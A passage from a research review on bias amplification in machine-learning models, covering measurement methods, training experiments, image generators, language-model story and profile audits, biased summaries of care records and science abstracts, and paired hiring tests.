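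Wang and Russakovsky's replacement starts from the change in each group's rate. For a group a and a task t (an activity or object),

Δ = P(model predicts t, given a) − P(t is present, given a)

They keep the sign of Δ if t and a occur together in the data more often than chance would produce, and reverse it if they do so less often, so a positive value means amplification. The score is the average of these values over all pairs of group and task. In the painting example, women's rate rises from 0.67 to 1 and men's falls from 0.33 to 0, so each contributes 0.33 and the score is 0.33.

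A companion version swaps a and t to measure whether the object or activity influences the model's guess about gender. The older measure combined the two directions, so it could not show which guesses were at fault when men's share of people with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. The error was in the guesses about gender, which labelled 78% of the people with keyboards as men. The model detected keyboards in pictures of men less often than it should have, so a developer who took the older result as a tendency to detect keyboards near men, and tried to fix the keyboard detector, would have been working on the wrong part of the system.

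The distinction also matters when developers try to hide gender. Wang and Russakovsky covered the people in the pictures, first with noise and then completely. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which suggested that hiding people had made the bias worse. The new measures show that gender had less influence on which objects the model predicted, while the objects had more influence on its predictions of gender because the pictures contained little other evidence of it. Developers can eliminate the second problem by removing the gender label if their application doesn't need it.

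Much of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues measured for objects came from the model's cut-off for labelling a person a man. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, although the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the overall share was right, amplification on the older measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' more elaborate method had reduced it only to 0.021. These results agree with the theory that choosing the likeliest answer exaggerates majorities and that moving the cut-off can cancel the effect with little downside.

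Even a sound measure of amplification depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky asked a small language model to fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, then scored the same answers against different baselines. Amplification was 0.137 when they assumed that "he" and "she" should be equally common, 0.037 compared with Wikipedia (part of the model's training data) and −0.125 compared with US employment statistics. They also point out that zero amplification does not imply fairness. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but its rate of wrongly classing people as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

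### Capacity, data and stage of training

Real datasets contain many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what causes a model to amplify one of them. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) therefore created a bias of known strength. They divided the categories of an image dataset at random into "positive" and "negative", and trained networks to tell the two apart. They also inverted the light and dark in some of the pictures, and treated the inverted pictures as one group and the rest as another. In a typical experiment they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to the label.

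The networks consistently amplified the bias except at the two extremes, when there was no bias to begin with or when inversion predicted the label perfectly and no stronger link was possible. The likeliest-answer argument may explain this. A network that can see that a picture is inverted, but can't make out what it shows, will be right 80% of the time if it always answers "negative".

On this account, amplification should depend on how easy the group is to recognise compared with the thing the model has to label. Hall and colleagues tested this by blending two photographs, one that determined the label and one that determined the group. The networks amplified the bias when the group photograph clearly dominated the blend and weakened it when that photograph was faint. This implies that amplification in applications depends partly on how visible a group is, which developers cannot control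 and may not be able to measure without building a model that predicts people's race or gender.

Amplification also changed greatly during training. It was strongest near the start, when the networks had learned to recognise inversion but little else. They were then accurate on pictures that fitted the planted link and very inaccurate on those that didn't, much like the late learning about minorities that Bachoc and colleagues describe. Amplification declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network had to detect inversion and the object determined the group, early training weakened the bias instead.

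Amplification was high in small networks, lowest at an intermediate size, and higher again in the largest networks. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on the easy clue because they can't learn the hard one, while large networks learn both and use the easy one to become more confident. They did not test these explanations separately. Accuracy, by contrast, kept improving with size. Amplification was also lowest when the penalty on large weights was nearly three times the one that gave the best accuracy, so developers may have to give up a little accuracy to reduce amplification.

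More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was reasonably large, as in the simulations by Leino and colleagues. Amplification was also low with very little data, probably because a network that has memorised a few pictures may not have learned the bias at all. All these results come from image networks choosing between two labels, with artificial groups. They are good evidence for the mechanism, but they can't be used to predict how strongly a language model will amplify a particular stereotype.

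### Balancing the data

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) shows that a network can be less accurate for one group than for another even when both have equal weight in the training data, and that training on both groups together can widen the gap. Giving every group equal weight, a common proposal for reducing bias, therefore removes one cause of unequal treatment but not all of them.

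Their amplification factor, a forerunner of the ratio in the theory of Subramonian and colleagues, divides the accuracy gap between groups in a shared model by the gap between models trained separately on each group. It concerns errors, whereas the measures used by Hall and colleagues track how often a model links a group with a label. This kind of amplification can therefore occur even in data that contain no such link.

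Bell and Sagun made artificial groups by combining an easy task with a hard one. In one experiment, the network had to separate flowers from aquatic mammals in one group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the other. Both groups had the same number of pictures. Across 30 such combinations, a widely used network called ResNet-18 had a factor of 1.19, with a margin of 0.12. LeNet, a much simpler network, had a factor of 0.84, so it narrowed the gaps, but the simple networks were inaccurate on both groups.

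The factor peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1. Developers often stop training early to save time or prevent memorisation, and this can therefore leave the weaker group further behind. Wider versions of ResNet-18 had factors close to 1. This suggests that a larger network may narrow the gap in accuracy between groups when the data contain no link between group and label, even though Hall and colleagues found that larger networks could strengthen such a link.

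Bell and Sagun trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from photographs in FairFace, a collection of faces that annotators labelled by apparent age and race. They gave each racial group the same number of pictures and the same mix of ages, then compared a model trained on all the groups with models trained on each group separately. The shared model was least accurate for faces labelled black. Its accuracy gaps between that group and the others were larger than expected from the separate models in all but one comparison. For faces labelled white, every gap was smaller than expected. In another test, which used photographs of household objects from around the world, the shared model was least accurate on objects from the poorest quarter of homes. The gaps were again wider than expected, although the researchers could not give every income group the same mix of objects.

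Bell and Sagun found that a deliberately unbalanced dataset worked better than a balanced one. The gaps between groups shrank when they increased the number of faces labelled black to 1.6 times that of any other group. Showing the model the existing pictures of that group twice as often also helped, but less. Difficulty depended on the network as well as the data, so inspecting the dataset alone would not have revealed a problem. Developers can apply this remedy only after training a model and finding out which group it serves badly.

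### The dispute over image generators

Generated pictures pose a harder problem of comparison than labels do, because people who type a prompt rarely write in the style of the captions from which the model learned. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* examines this mismatch in Stable Diffusion, using its public training data. The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of 62 occupations with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

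|G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 points away from an even split, so the formula gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which appears to be clear evidence that the model amplified the imbalance in its training data.

But caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training data and only 30% of the male ones. The word "engineer" by itself therefore accompanied mostly pictures of men. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. They were also 10% of the engineers in the generated pictures. Captions also used the names of occupations in senses that didn't match the generated pictures. A "president"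 in the training data might run a local business association, while the generated presidents looked like heads of state.

The researchers removed these differences step by step, and the apparent amplification fell each time:

| Training captions used for comparison | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 |
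| Those most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar and without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Only those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look more faithful than it is, because many captions state the person's gender and the model draws a woman when the prompt asks for one. The 2.05 points for captions without gender words are a better estimate of what the model itself adds.

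Some amplification remains unexplained. In the closest comparison that kept the short prompts, it was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the remaining amplification was too large for chance to explain. Small changes in wording could also reverse the majority gender for an occupation, since a "portrait photo" of an attorney usually showed a man, while an attorney "at work" was usually a woman. The averages miss this kind of change between training and generation because they exclude occupations in which the majority gender switched. The researchers also used another AI model, CLIP, to identify gender, although Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to interpret prompts.

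Earlier work by Friedrich and colleagues, which the paper discusses, had found amplification in Stable Diffusion by choosing training pictures that resembled the prompts, without relying on captions. Matching by caption shows what the model learned to associate with particular wording, while matching by picture shows how common women are among all the relevant images. The captions provide convincing evidence that most of the 12.57 points came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. Users still get pictures of engineers in which only one in ten is a woman. If the mismatch is the main cause, rewriting captions to resemble real prompts might help more than changing the training algorithm, as the researchers suggest.

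The comparison changed the captions and prompts but not the settings used to generate a picture from a prompt. *How I Met Your Bias*, released in December 2025, shows that these settings matter too. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. Users and developers can choose the number of steps, how much fresh noise to add along the way, and how strongly the prompt guides each step. The researchers varied these settings without changing the trained model.

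Stronger guidance consistently increased bias. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it. Guidance exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

where w is the strength of the guidance. Suppose men appear in 70% of pictures of lawyers and in 50% of all pictures. The prompt "lawyer" then shifts the prediction towards men, and guidance multiplies the shift. Roughly, it multiplies each gender's share by (share among lawyers / share among all pictures)^w. At w = 2, this gives 0.7 × 1.4² = 1.37 for men and 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.11 for women, so men's share rises to about 93%. Real generators follow this calculation only approximately, but it explains why guidance can act like a low temperature in a language model. If men made up 70% of all the pictures as well,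 guidance would have no gender difference to exaggerate.

The researchers trained small models on coloured digits and on faces in which age and gender were closely linked, so they knew how strong the bias in the data was. The models' pictures were less biased than the data with weak guidance and few steps, and more biased with strong guidance. The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer, varying only the number of steps. As the number of steps rose, women's share of the portraits fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of its earlier level. A score for picture quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing, so a moderate number of steps may give good pictures with slightly less bias.

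Adding more fresh noise generally increased the bias, although the researchers had expected it to produce more unusual pictures. Their untested explanation is that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common kind of image, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one.

These results make "the bias of the model" hard to define, since the same trained model can be more or less biased than its data. The researchers suggest that using a very large number of steps most accurately shows what the model learned, because it solves the underlying equations most exactly. If so, the lower bias with few steps would be an error, though a useful one. The lawyer portraits don't establish whether any setting amplifies the bias, because the researchers had no figure for Stable Diffusion's training data.

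### Language models during training

Some developers of open language models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to give the most detailed account so far of when stereotypes appear.

 They tested more than 780 checkpoints, mainly from versions of OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models with public training data.

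The tests consist of pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. One pair describes Italians as lazy in one sentence and diligent in the other. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so a model with no overall preference would score 50%. This method works even on early checkpoints, which often could not give a valid answer to a question.

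In the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pre-training and then changed little. The model was acquiring basic language skills over the same period. Yahia and colleagues argue that it learns both from the same source, namely which words occur together. To check this, they measured how strongly the words in each test sentence are associated in the training data, using

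PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

where P(x, y) is the probability that words x and y occur together. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is zero if they occur together as often as chance would produce and positive if they do so more often. The model tended to prefer the stereotype most strongly where the data favoured it most strongly, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training and consistently present from step 2,000 onwards.

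That is good evidence that the stereotypes come from the data. It doesn't show whether the model strengthens them, because people wrote the sentences specifically for the test, and no one knows what score would exactly match the training text. A model that scores 62% could be reflecting, amplifying or weakening the stereotypes in its data.

Post-training changed the scores only slightly, and not always in the same direction. The average preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers also scrambled a model's internal representation of the group in a sentence, which disrupted its preference for the stereotype, then restored individual parts to see which ones brought the preference back. Parts copied from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own parts did,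 so post-training seems to leave the underlying mechanism in place.

This appears to conflict with the results of Gadhia and colleagues, who found that every stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character in OLMo 3's stories. However, both the models and the tests differ. Sentence pairs measure which of two given texts a model assigns a higher probability, while stories show what it writes when the content is left open. A model can keep its ranking of stereotypes and still write about women much more often. Stories can also reveal changes that sentence pairs miss. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender, post-training made stories about men more varied, but the gain for women was smaller after the first stage and no longer statistically significant after the later ones.

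Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the initial weights, among other things. The overall scores were similar, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by as much as 19 percentage points. Some types of bias are tested with fewer than 100 sentence pairs, so a few changed preferences can change a score substantially. Wang and Russakovsky had warned about such variation in image models, and found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness reported results without any margin of error.

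Whether better data reduce bias can depend on the type of bias, how it is measured and which collection of text is used. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of data. Removing text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentence pairs, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing any one source raised the score for physical appearance on one set and for religion on the other. On one set, keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall score by 3.70 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

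Some of these differences may be due to chance. The overall score on the same set of pairs had a standard deviation of 1.21 points between random seeds, so two models trained on identical data would often differ by one or two points. That estimate comes from smaller models, but the comparison of data mixtures used only one seed per mixture. The 1.85-point improvement is therefore weak evidence that filtering helped, and the 3.70-point increase is somewhat stronger evidence that filtering can do harm.

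Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to address bias during pre-training, because later stages change it so little. Their results support the claim about later stages better than the recommendation, since none of the filters or mixtures they tried reduced every type of bias. They tested only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and their filters selected documents for quality, not for how they portray people. It is not yet known whether filtering aimed directly at stereotypes would work better in a large model.

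## Tests of how finished models portray people

Researchers have to rely on audits to find out how most commercial models portray people. They send a model the same prompt many times, count who appears in the answers, and compare the counts with official statistics or with what people produce when given the same task. Any amplification they find is therefore relative to those statistics or to people's responses, not to the training data.

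The cause is also unclear. It could be the data, post-training, a generation setting or, as in the dispute over captions, the wording of the prompt. Some products alter a user's prompt before the model receives it, which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) call "shadow prompting" in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*.

### Animal stories from six models

A talking bear in a story has no true gender, so the natural baseline is the gender people imagine for it. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and then arrives. They used seven animals, four places (a farm, a kitchen, a river and a store) and two or three temperatures per model. They ran each combination 50 times, producing 23,800 stories.

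Software then found the pronouns that referred to the animal. "He" counted as masculine, "she" as feminine, and "it" or "they" as neutral. Some stories used no pronoun. The researchers labelled 200 stories by hand and found the software about 95% accurate. All its mistakes in that sample were stories wrongly labelled feminine, so the true number of female characters may be even lower than reported.

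The comparison used 1,327 answers that people gave to an almost identical prompt from *The Pudding*, a data-journalism outlet. These people saw only the river version.

| Author and setting | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine characters per feminine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 3 |
| Models, river | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 11 |
| Models, all four settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 19 |

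Across all four settings, the models' share of masculine characters is almost the same as people's, but the models have about 19 masculine characters for each feminine one, compared with about 3 for people. The models' neutral share is 10.5 percentage points higher than people's and their feminine share is 11.2 points lower, so the additional neutral characters seem to have replaced feminine ones almost exclusively.

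The river stories give a fairer comparison, and Finkley and colleagues used only those 5,950 stories for their statistical test comparing models with people. In these stories the masculine share does fall, by about a fifth, while the feminine share falls by about four-fifths. Their best-known figure, that models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine character, comes from all four settings, and it drops to about five times for the river stories alone.

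The survey respondents followed *The Pudding* on social media or by email and could win merchandise by taking part, so they were not a random sample. More of them identified as female (578) than as male (413). They may have imagined more female animals than the general public would, but the public would have to differ greatly from them to match the models. Respondents used "they" in about 3% of their answers, according to the University of Washington, whereas only two of the models' 23,800 stories used it for a single animal.

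In the models' stories, some animals were almost never female. Out of 3,400 stories about each animal, the bear was female in 8, the dog in 19 and the rabbit in 43. In stories written by people, 11% to 15% of these animals were female. Cats accounted for more than half of the models' female characters.

Temperature had little effect. Five of the six models have a default temperature of 1, which leaves their probabilities unchanged, so sharpened sampling can't explain the shortage of female characters. The shortage must already be present in the probabilities the models learned.

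### Can a neutral default erase a group?

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutral wording can make a bias worse while appearing to remove it. Writing "it" when an animal's gender is unclear avoids an assumption, but when the models did assign a gender, they used masculine 95% of the time. A child who reads many such stories will meet many neutral and male animals but hardly any female ones. The researchers suspect that developers encourage neutral wording as a safeguard against bias, and they recommend spreading genders more evenly across characters instead.

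The differences between models support only part of this argument:

| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine characters per feminine one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 4 |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 130 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 37 |
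| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 36 |

These results don't show that neutral defaults cause the imbalance between male and female characters. If they did, the most neutral models should have the most lopsided characters. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, but its ratio was close to people's. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 used neutral wording least and still had about 36 male characters for every female one. Mistral Medium does fit the prediction, with 9 female characters in 4,200 stories, so neutral wording can hide a strong preference for male characters.

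It is also unclear whether developers intended the neutral wording. "It" is an ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the people in the survey avoided gender too. Finkley and colleagues chose animal stories partly because they expected that developers had not prepared models for them. If they were right, a deliberate safeguard is less likely. A safeguard designed for stories about people could also have affected stories about animals, but testing that would require copies of the models from before and after post-training.

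OLMo 3's portrayal of gender in one kind of story is a poor guide to its portrayal in another. When Gadhia and colleagues asked it for stories about workers, women made up a larger share of most occupations than they do in US labour statistics, but in its stories about animals, only about one in five gendered characters was female. A developer who checked only the stories about workers could conclude that the model favours women in general.

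### Pictures of workers and of "a person"

Bianchi and colleagues tested earlier image generators in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022). Ordinary prompts that mentioned only a trait, a job or an object produced stereotyped pictures. Neither developers' safeguards nor users' requests for pictures that contradicted specific stereotypes solved the problem.

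Later generators differ widely from one another. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 commercial systems the same 75 prompts, each describing a person at work without mentioning gender. The systems refused a few requests and produced 965 pictures.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
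| Mixed | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Mostly female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the systems amplify gender stereotypes, which is true for the mostly male jobs. In the mostly female jobs, though, the pictures showed a slightly higher share of men than the workforce has, which weakened the stereotype a little. All three rows fit a general shift towards men better than they fit a pattern of exaggerated stereotypes.

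Men's overall share ranged from 46.7% in Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% in Recraft V3. Each system produced at most 75 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap between the highest and lowest shares is therefore meaningful, but the order of systems with similar shares is not. Contreras works for Aymara, whose testing software generated the prompts and evaluated the pictures. A person checked 140 of the evaluations and agreed with 96% of them.

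Newer versions of a generator don't always portray workers more accurately. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Women hold about half of these jobs on average. Men appeared in 77% of the pictures from each of the two oldest versions, 81% from the next, SDXL, and 70% from the newest, SD 3 Medium.

Many of these pictures reversed the real pattern instead of exaggerating it. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but appeared in only 31% of SDXL's pictures of hair stylists. Across the ten jobs historically associated with women, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. The commercial systems in Contreras's test did not have this problem on average, so learning from pictures on the web doesn't inevitably cause it. Gupta and Brown used a fairly strong guidance setting of 7.5 for every version. A weaker setting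 might have given different shares, since stronger guidance increased bias in *How I Met Your Bias*.

Two leading image generators skew toward opposite genders when the prompt doesn't mention a job. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being". Face-analysis software classified 93.7% of Gemini's 1,600 people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. Averaging the two gives 61.5% women, which is far from either system's result.

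The gender of the people GPT Image drew depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It drew men for 99.2% of the prompts asking for "a human being" but women for 72.5% of those asking for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women whatever the wording. The software classified about 96% of the people drawn by each system as white. That is far above the white share of the world's population, although the gap would probably be smaller with a different baseline, such as English-language photographs.

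The opposite results for gender suggest that developers' choices of data, training or settings can override any pattern common to pictures on the web.

### Overcorrection

Attempts to counter one stereotype can misrepresent people in a different way. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, had four language models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of American workers in 41 occupations, then compared the profiles with US labour statistics. The prompt named only the job and the country, and the model filled in details such as name, gender, ethnicity and salary.

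The models usually gave nearly everyone in an occupation the same gender. For the typical occupation, the more common gender made up 100% of the profiles from DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% from GPT-4 and 89% from Gemini 2.5. The theory predicts this for a system that nearly always gives its most likely answer. However, in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles had the gender that is in the minority in reality. In 20 of those 27, the profiles were mostly of women.

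Women are 23% of US chefs but made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs in each model's profiles. In Gemini's profiles, 85% of software developers were women, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of engineers were women, compared with 15%. Van der Linden and colleagues attribute this kind of overrepresentation to overcorrection by developers. That is plausible, because post-training made women more common in OLMo 3's stories about workers, but the profiles alone aren't enough to confirm it for Gemini.

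The same models could exaggerate one pattern and remove another. The racial makeup of Gemini's profiles varied across occupations about as much as it does in the real workforce, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic. Three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, although the median gap in official figures for the jobs compared was $7,592 in men's favour.

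The gaps for white and Hispanic workers partly reflect how the two sources label people. White workers' share was about 31 points lower in the profiles than in the labour statistics, and Hispanic workers' share was 17 points higher. The official figures can count one worker as both white and Hispanic, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of profiles. Hispanic workers who count as white in the statistics would therefore usually be left out of the white total in the profiles. This difference in labelling can't explain why Black workers, whose share was 9 points too low, were missing from many occupations.

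Asking for diversity in the prompt has unpredictable effects. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that such requests made the people drawn by Imagen 4.0 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo much more varied but hardly changed the output of DALL·E 3. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected, replacing one uniform set of people with another.

Whether a more even distribution is an improvement depends on the task. Making half of all fictional bears female misrepresents nobody, so the remedy that Finkley and colleagues propose does little harm there. An even split among construction workers might suit a recruitment poster, but it would mislead readers of a report on the labour market, because 4% of US construction workers are women, according to the figures Gupta and Brown used.

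### Stereotypes in ten languages

Tests that ask a model to recognise a stereotype have become too easy for leading systems. Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of such questions. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for stereotypes in about 650,000 stories that 23 models wrote in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview, and left the rest to the model. Three language models then extracted details such as the character's education, religion and job.

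For a fixed characteristic a and a chosen characteristic b, the strength of the association is

lift(a, b) = P(b, given a) / P(b)

where P(b) is the share of all the stories compared that have characteristic b. Suppose 2% of all characters are Jewish, but 7% of those with a high income are. The lift is then 7/2 = 3.5. The researchers kept associations with a lift of at least 2 that were too strong to be due to chance, and asked 247 people in the UK whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

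Every model produced harmful associations by this standard, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. There were also about 200 harmless ones, such as older people being retired. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts and people on low incomes with little education. Le Jeune and colleagues report that twelve models made characters in business, finance or law disproportionately Jewish, with a lift of 8.8. Larger and more capable models did no better than others.

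These results show that the stereotypes are widespread, but not that the models amplify them. Lift compares a model's stories with its other stories, not with the world or the training data. Low income and little education are correlated in reality, and a lift of 2.6 in the stories could be higher or lower than the real figure. Le Jeune and colleagues asked their participants whether each pattern was common in reality, but people's impressions are less reliable than statistics.

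Testing in one language can miss many of a model's harmful associations. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages associated with developing countries. Since all the raters lived in the UK and about 90% were white, they may have overlooked stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise as harmful. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, though they have published their data and code for others to check.

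The wording of instructions mattered here too. Telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters did not. Models also produced associations that they rated as harmful when asked, so a model that can recognise a stereotype may still use it in its stories.

### Summaries of care records

When a model summarises a document, researchers can compare the summary with the original text. They can also change one detail of that text and see whether the summary changes in ways it shouldn't. Rickman, at the London School of Economics, did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), using real notes from a London council about 617 older people. Each note had a male and a female version that were otherwise the same. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths,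 producing 29,616 summaries.

Google's Gemma described women's needs less directly than men's in its summaries. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. It described one 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the gender was changed, it described a woman who was independent "despite her limitations". Words about physical health were 4.7% more common in men's summaries, and words about mental health were 8.1% more common.

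Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any of the study's measures. Two older models, BART and T5, showed some differences, but fewer than Gemma. Since the paired notes contained the same needs, Gemma distorted its context rather than exaggerating a difference already there. It must have acquired this tendency in training.

Llama 3 also prepared the paired notes, which might have given it an advantage. To reduce this risk, Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences differed in length, not counting words for gender. Rickman also found similar results with about 400 invented notes. The real notes had at most 500 words, while full care records can span decades.

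Gemma mostly left information out of women's summaries rather than inventing problems for men. In about 1.6 million checks for medical terms, Rickman found only 18 terms that a model had made up. Omissions are hard for a busy social worker to notice because nothing in the summary is false. The study did not test whether social workers would offer women less care after reading the summaries.

### Summaries of scientific research

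Models can also make a finding sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee collected ten models' summaries of scientific abstracts and articles, 4,900 in all, and checked whether they broadened findings by turning a result about the people in a trial into a claim about a whole group, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment for this group.

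Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. Many more of the summaries did, especially when the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Broad conclusions after a simple request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
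| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Summaries from four of the ten models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of Claude, did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but this does not prove that the models had no effect. Broad conclusions appeared in 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries, twice the rate in the medical abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Claude 2 is the clearest example of no effect, with broad conclusions in 19% of its summaries.

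Expert summaries of medical articles in *NEJM Journal Watch* did not draw significantly broader conclusions than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. The shares of broad summaries differ by a smaller factor than the odds. If 30% of the expert summaries were broad, for example, about 68% of the models' would be.

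The standard is also strict, because changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as broadening, although many readers would draw the same conclusion from both. The experts wrote for other doctors, so press officers or journalists might compare less favourably with the models.

Setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. A low temperature favours the most likely answer, so it would improve accuracy here if that answer usually kept the original's careful wording. The same setting can, however, exaggerate a majority in a story or a list of names.

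Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025 overgeneralised more than the older ones, but later models may do better. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer without inventing or distorting anything in 75 answers. However, answering specific questions is a different task from summarising, and finding no inventions or distortions in 75 answers is still compatible with a rate of up to about 4%. The larger models also left out more information than the smaller ones, and omission was the main way Gemma understated women's needs.

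## Tests of how finished models judge people

Rickman's method of changing only the gender in a care record also works for testing decisions. In a paired test, researchers give a model two versions of the same material that differ in a single cue, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect, and ask for a decision about the person described. If the decisions differ consistently, the cue must be the cause.

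Economists developed the method to study employers. In one experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the test with language models in place of recruiters. They matched 6,006 real job adverts with invented candidates, four pairs to each advert, and changed only the name within a pair. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for each candidate. The race gap is

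(pairs with a "yes" only for the White-sounding name − pairs with a "yes" only for the Black-sounding name) / all pairs

Out of 24,024 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the White-sounding name in 953 and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, the name made no difference.

A paired test can reveal bias without any outside statistics, since both versions should get the same answer. Testing whether the model amplifies bias requires a baseline, and the natural one is employers. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, give the gap in the experiment by Kline and colleagues as 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues use 1.6, the figure after adjusting for employer and occupation. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore either matched human recruiters or was slightly more biased, depending on which figure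 is the better comparison.

### Rejecting a stereotype and still acting on it

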